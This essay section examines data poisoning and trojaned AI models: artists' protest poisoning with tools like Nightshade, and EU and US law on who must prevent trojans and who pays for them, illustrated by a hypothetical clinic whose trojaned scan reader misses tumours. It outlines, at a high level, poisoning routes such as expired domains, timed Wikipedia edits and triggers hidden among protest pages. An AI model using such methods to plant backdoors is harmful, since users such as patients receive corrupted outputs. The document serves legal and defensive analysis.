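Some artists spoil training data on purpose and consider it justified. According to Zhang and colleagues, artists complain that AI developers use their work without consent and that the models can imitate their styles, and they fear losing their jobs. Researchers have built tools that make small protective changes to a picture before the artist publishes it. Fewer than 100 images altered with one of these tools, Nightshade, can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of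 its release.

An artist who uses such a tool changes only their own pictures, and no company is obliged to copy them. Owners of websites that trap crawlers or feed them errors can make a similar argument, since crawlers that don't visit their sites are unaffected. If enough people did this, asking for permission might cost developers less than cleaning up the data they had taken.

One objection to poisoning training data in protest is that it may harm people other than its targets. A student who asks a coding assistant for help did not copy anyone's website, but could receive a faulty program because somebody fed poisoned data to a crawler. Small projects may also suffer more than the companies the protesters are angry with, because a large company has more staff to work on countermeasures. For example, protective changes to pictures weaken when developers adapt their training or simply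 enlarge the images. How much harm reaches users is still unknown.

Different kinds of protest also deserve different judgements. Blocking a crawler deprives later users of some data but doesn't mislead them, and the same is mostly true of altering a picture to protect an artist's style. Publishing false facts and broken code is harder to defend, because it works only by making the model's answers worse for the people who rely on them. It is also uncommon. Of the 3,312 actions against AI that Zhang and colleagues identified in Reddit posts, only 4.6% involved data poisoning, while more than half targeted crawling or training data in general, mainly by altering images. Within the same community, people who posted about such actions were less likely than others to post abuse.

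Protesters who poison training data usually want the public to know what they are doing, and their tools don't plant triggers. But their work could help someone with worse intentions hide a Trojan attack. A developer who found a few hundred strange pages in a training set might reasonably attribute them to protest, delete the obvious ones, and never look for the handful that shared a trigger.

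## Law and official guidance: who must prevent it and who pays

Hardly any law mentions trojans, so who must prevent them and who pays for any damage depend mostly on general rules about product safety, computer crime and negligence. The European Union has gone further than most by mentioning data poisoning in its legislation, but it has postponed the duties most relevant to trojans.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

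The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on the "providers" of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them and sell them under their own names. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must make these systems resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. "Where appropriate", they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components.

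This covers most of the ways a trojan can get into a model, including through a download. But the article doesn't prescribe a test for hidden triggers, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves it unclear how much checking is enough. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, though a trojan would barely change that figure.

Article 15 also covers natural trojans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an attack. The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, so a regulator who found a trigger-like weakness could ask the provider to deal with it without first proving sabotage.

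High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I lists products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I and follow their own laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's model for reading road signs. The act excludes purely military systems. Malware detectors, spam filters and coding assistants usually don't count as high-risk, although they are among the more plausible targets for a trojan.

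In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

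A system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that sold its first scan reader in July 2028 could therefore sell identical copies to private clinics for years without complying with Article 15.

The act also deals with companies that build on other companies' models. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this agreement is meant to let providers who rely on other companies' components meet their own obligations. The July amendment added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking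 the requirement.

Developers who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model such as a large language model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, they should be encouraged rather than required to publish model cards and data sheets, which describe a model and its training data.

Article 15 may never apply directly to most medical software. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform under which AI medical devices would stay within the act but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the Commission could add specific requirements later. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the campaign group Health Action International, objected to a similar change that members of the European Parliament were considering, arguing that devices would keep the label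 "high-risk" without any meaningful duties.

MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, favours a single set of rules over parallel requirements in the AI Act and device law, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The July amendment kept the parallel requirements, and the dispute moved to the reform of device law. The Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. The same day TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations whose members have a commercial interest in independent testing, warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

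### When a defective model injures somebody

In the EU, the maker of a defective product must compensate people injured by the product, even if the maker took reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

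A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity weakness can be a defect. Once someone proves that one product is defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. This could help victims of trojans, since every copy of a trojaned model has the same weights.

Under Article 13, an act by a third party, such as an attacker, does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also helped cause the damage. The maker also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

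However, the directive doesn't cover many of the losses a trojan could cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A government agency could not use the directive to recover benefits it had paid to fraudsters. A person wrongly refused a loan by a trojaned model could not claim either, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. Both would have to rely on other laws or on a contract.

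The maker's best defence may be that nobody could have found the trojan. Article 11 exempts a maker from liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time was not enough to discover the defect. The maker's own ignorance is no excuse, but a lawyer could cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some trojans are undetectable.

Courts disagreed about the equivalent defence in the 1985 rules when patients caught viruses from donated blood. In 1999, an Amsterdam court excused a blood bank because no test could have found HIV in the donation. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court refused to excuse suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because the risk was already known, even though the suppliers couldn't tell which donations were infected.

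Trojans raise the same problem, because developers have known about them since 2017 but may be unable to tell which models have one. The supplier would pay under the English court's reasoning, but the patient would bear the loss under the Dutch court's. Neither decision settles the matter for other countries. Member states can also keep existing exceptions to the defence, or remove it for specific types of product when the public interest justifies this, so the outcome may depend on where the patient lives.

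### Poisoning a web page under US law

The main federal law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, clearly covers an attacker who breaks into a server to alter a model, but it is much less clear whether it covers someone who poisons a public web page. A person who buys an expired domain owns it and can generally choose what to publish there, and a Wikipedia vandal uses an edit button open to almost everyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may obtain information from a computer don't exceed their authorised access just because their purpose is improper. A bad motive alone would therefore probably not make the use of an open website unauthorised access.

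Prosecutors might have more success with another part of the act, which makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a trojan arguably impairs a model's integrity. But the developer's own crawler fetched the page and the developer chose to train on it, so the defence could argue that the poisoner neither transmitted anything nor damaged the developer's computer.

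The prosecutor would also have to prove intent. Messages in which the poisoner discussed the trigger and the target would be strong evidence, but a few strange web pages could be a joke, a protest or a mistake. An attacker who used the trojan to obtain money by deception would be easier to prosecute, because wire fraud doesn't require unauthorized access to a computer.

To win compensation for negligence in the United States, a victim generally has to show that the supplier owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly, and caused the harm. The victim would struggle to show carelessness if good detectors also miss the trojan. They would have a better case if the supplier had downloaded the model from an unknown account or ignored a failed hash check.

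Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business that bought a trojaned model may have to rely on its contract. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide software "as is" and disclaim liability. A large hospital might persuade its supplier to guarantee where the model came from, allow inspections and cover losses, but a small clinic is more likely to get the supplier's standard terms.

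Injured people might not have to prove carelessness if they sue under product liability law, but US courts haven't agreed on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

Newer American rules cover parts of the problem. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI contractors that addresses insider threats and data poisoning. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, including unauthorised changes to a model's weights that result in injury or death. Neither rule would do much to protect a clinic that uses a small fine-tuned model.

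### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives developers and regulators a shared vocabulary and describes defences and their limits. It is voluntary and doesn't require any particular test.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which gives more practical advice. It recommends getting data from reliable sources, recording where it came from, checking hashes, signing approved changes and restricting access. It also discusses the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied, which use expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits.

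For models trained by somebody else, the agencies suggest that the developer should be able to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate would not cover poisoned data that the developer had missed.

This guidance doesn't bind private companies, but it could affect who pays for the damage, because a court deciding whether a supplier took reasonable care can consider what official bodies recommended at the time. Following the advice would leave records that an investigator could use, though it wouldn't prove that a model was free of Trojans.

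### A clinic with a trojaned scan reader

Suppose a private clinic in an EU country buys software that looks for tumours in scans. The supplier first sold it in 2027, after fine-tuning a free image model that volunteers had published on a repository. The volunteers had unknowingly trained their model on pictures that an outsider had poisoned, and the trojan survived the fine-tuning. When a patient's scan contains the trigger, the software reports no tumour, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for a year.

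**The poisoner** is the most blameworthy and probably the hardest to sue. The patient would have to identify whoever published the pictures, show that the model was trained on them, and show that this training produced the trigger. The volunteers may not have kept a copy of the data, and the website may have disappeared. Even with complete records, the patient might trace the pictures only to a domain bought under a false name.

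**The repository** is unlikely to pay if it only hosted the files. Under the liability directive, putting free software on an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market unless it is done as part of a commercial activity. An online platform can be liable if it leads consumers to think it is the seller and then fails to identify a responsible company. Here, though, the supplier was a business downloading a free file. A claim under other laws would be stronger if the repository had ignored a credible warning about the model.

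**The model's authors** are probably also exempt, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists several open-source exemptions in that law too. A company that released the model to attract customers to its paid services would be in a weaker position. Whether a model is open-source could also be disputed if its authors publish the weights but restrict their use or keep the training code secret.

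**The supplier** is the best party for the patient to sue. It counts as the manufacturer, and the directive makes it liable for defects in free components that it builds into its product. The patient doesn't have to prove whether the trojan came from the web, the volunteers or the supplier's own staff.

The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the supplier refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive gives AI as an example of such complexity, and the patient does not have to explain how the system works.

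Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption that the product is defective. But this software went on sale before August 2028, so the patient can't rely on a breach of Article 15 and would have to show a breach of existing medical device law instead.

Proof is most likely to fail at the first step, because the patient knows only that the software missed one tumour, and models without trojans miss tumours too. In the earlier hospital example, a trojan aimed at one clinic raised the number of missed tumours from 100 to 118 a year. The trojan caused only about 15% of all the misses, but 90% of the 20 at the targeted clinic. The strength of a patient's case could therefore depend on whether anyone had sorted the errors by clinic.

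The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. The supplier would owe the patient just as much if a doctor had read the same scan and also missed the tumour. The supplier could still argue that the trojan was undiscoverable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

**The clinic** can't use the directive to recover lost income or the cost of replacing the software, so it has to rely on its contract with the supplier. The patient may also sue the clinic if it let the software clear scans without a doctor's review. If the clinic fine-tuned the free model for its own use, it could count as the manufacturer. Whoever sues, the clinic will need to have kept the original scan and the exact version of the software.

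### Whether to require tests or lists of components

Such claims are hard to prove, which is an argument for making tests compulsory. Suppose the trojan risk in a product would cause an average of €1 million in harm over the product's life, and checks costing €100,000 would prevent €500,000 of that harm. If victims could prove their case for only one euro in every 20 of harm, the checks would save the supplier only €25,000 in compensation. The supplier would therefore have a financial reason to skip the checks if the law didn't require them.

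This argument works only if the checks are effective, and existing detectors are unreliable, especially against an attacker who knows the official test. Testing could also weaken victims' court cases, because a supplier whose model had passed would have better evidence that the defect could not have been discovered. Small companies would struggle most with the cost, and volunteers might stop publishing models if the rules applied to them.

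A regulator could require suppliers of medical software to report errors separately for each clinic and to keep old model versions. These requirements would be useful even if nobody could detect a trojan, because they would give patients the evidence they are most likely to lack. They are a better starting point for legislation than a compulsory search for triggers.

A compulsory list of the models and datasets in a product, like the record Verma and Patel propose, would mainly help after someone had discovered a trojan. US law already requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a similar list of each device's software components, including open-source ones. That list does not have to identify the data used to train a model, so it might reveal nothing about a poisoned dataset.

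Suppliers may object that lists would expose trade secrets, and an attacker could use a public list to find products built on a model with a known trojan. Giving the list only to regulators and customers would reduce both problems. A larger weakness is that a list is only as detailed as its author's records. An entry that names a web crawl of a billion pages would be accurate, but it wouldn't identify the few hundred poisoned pages.
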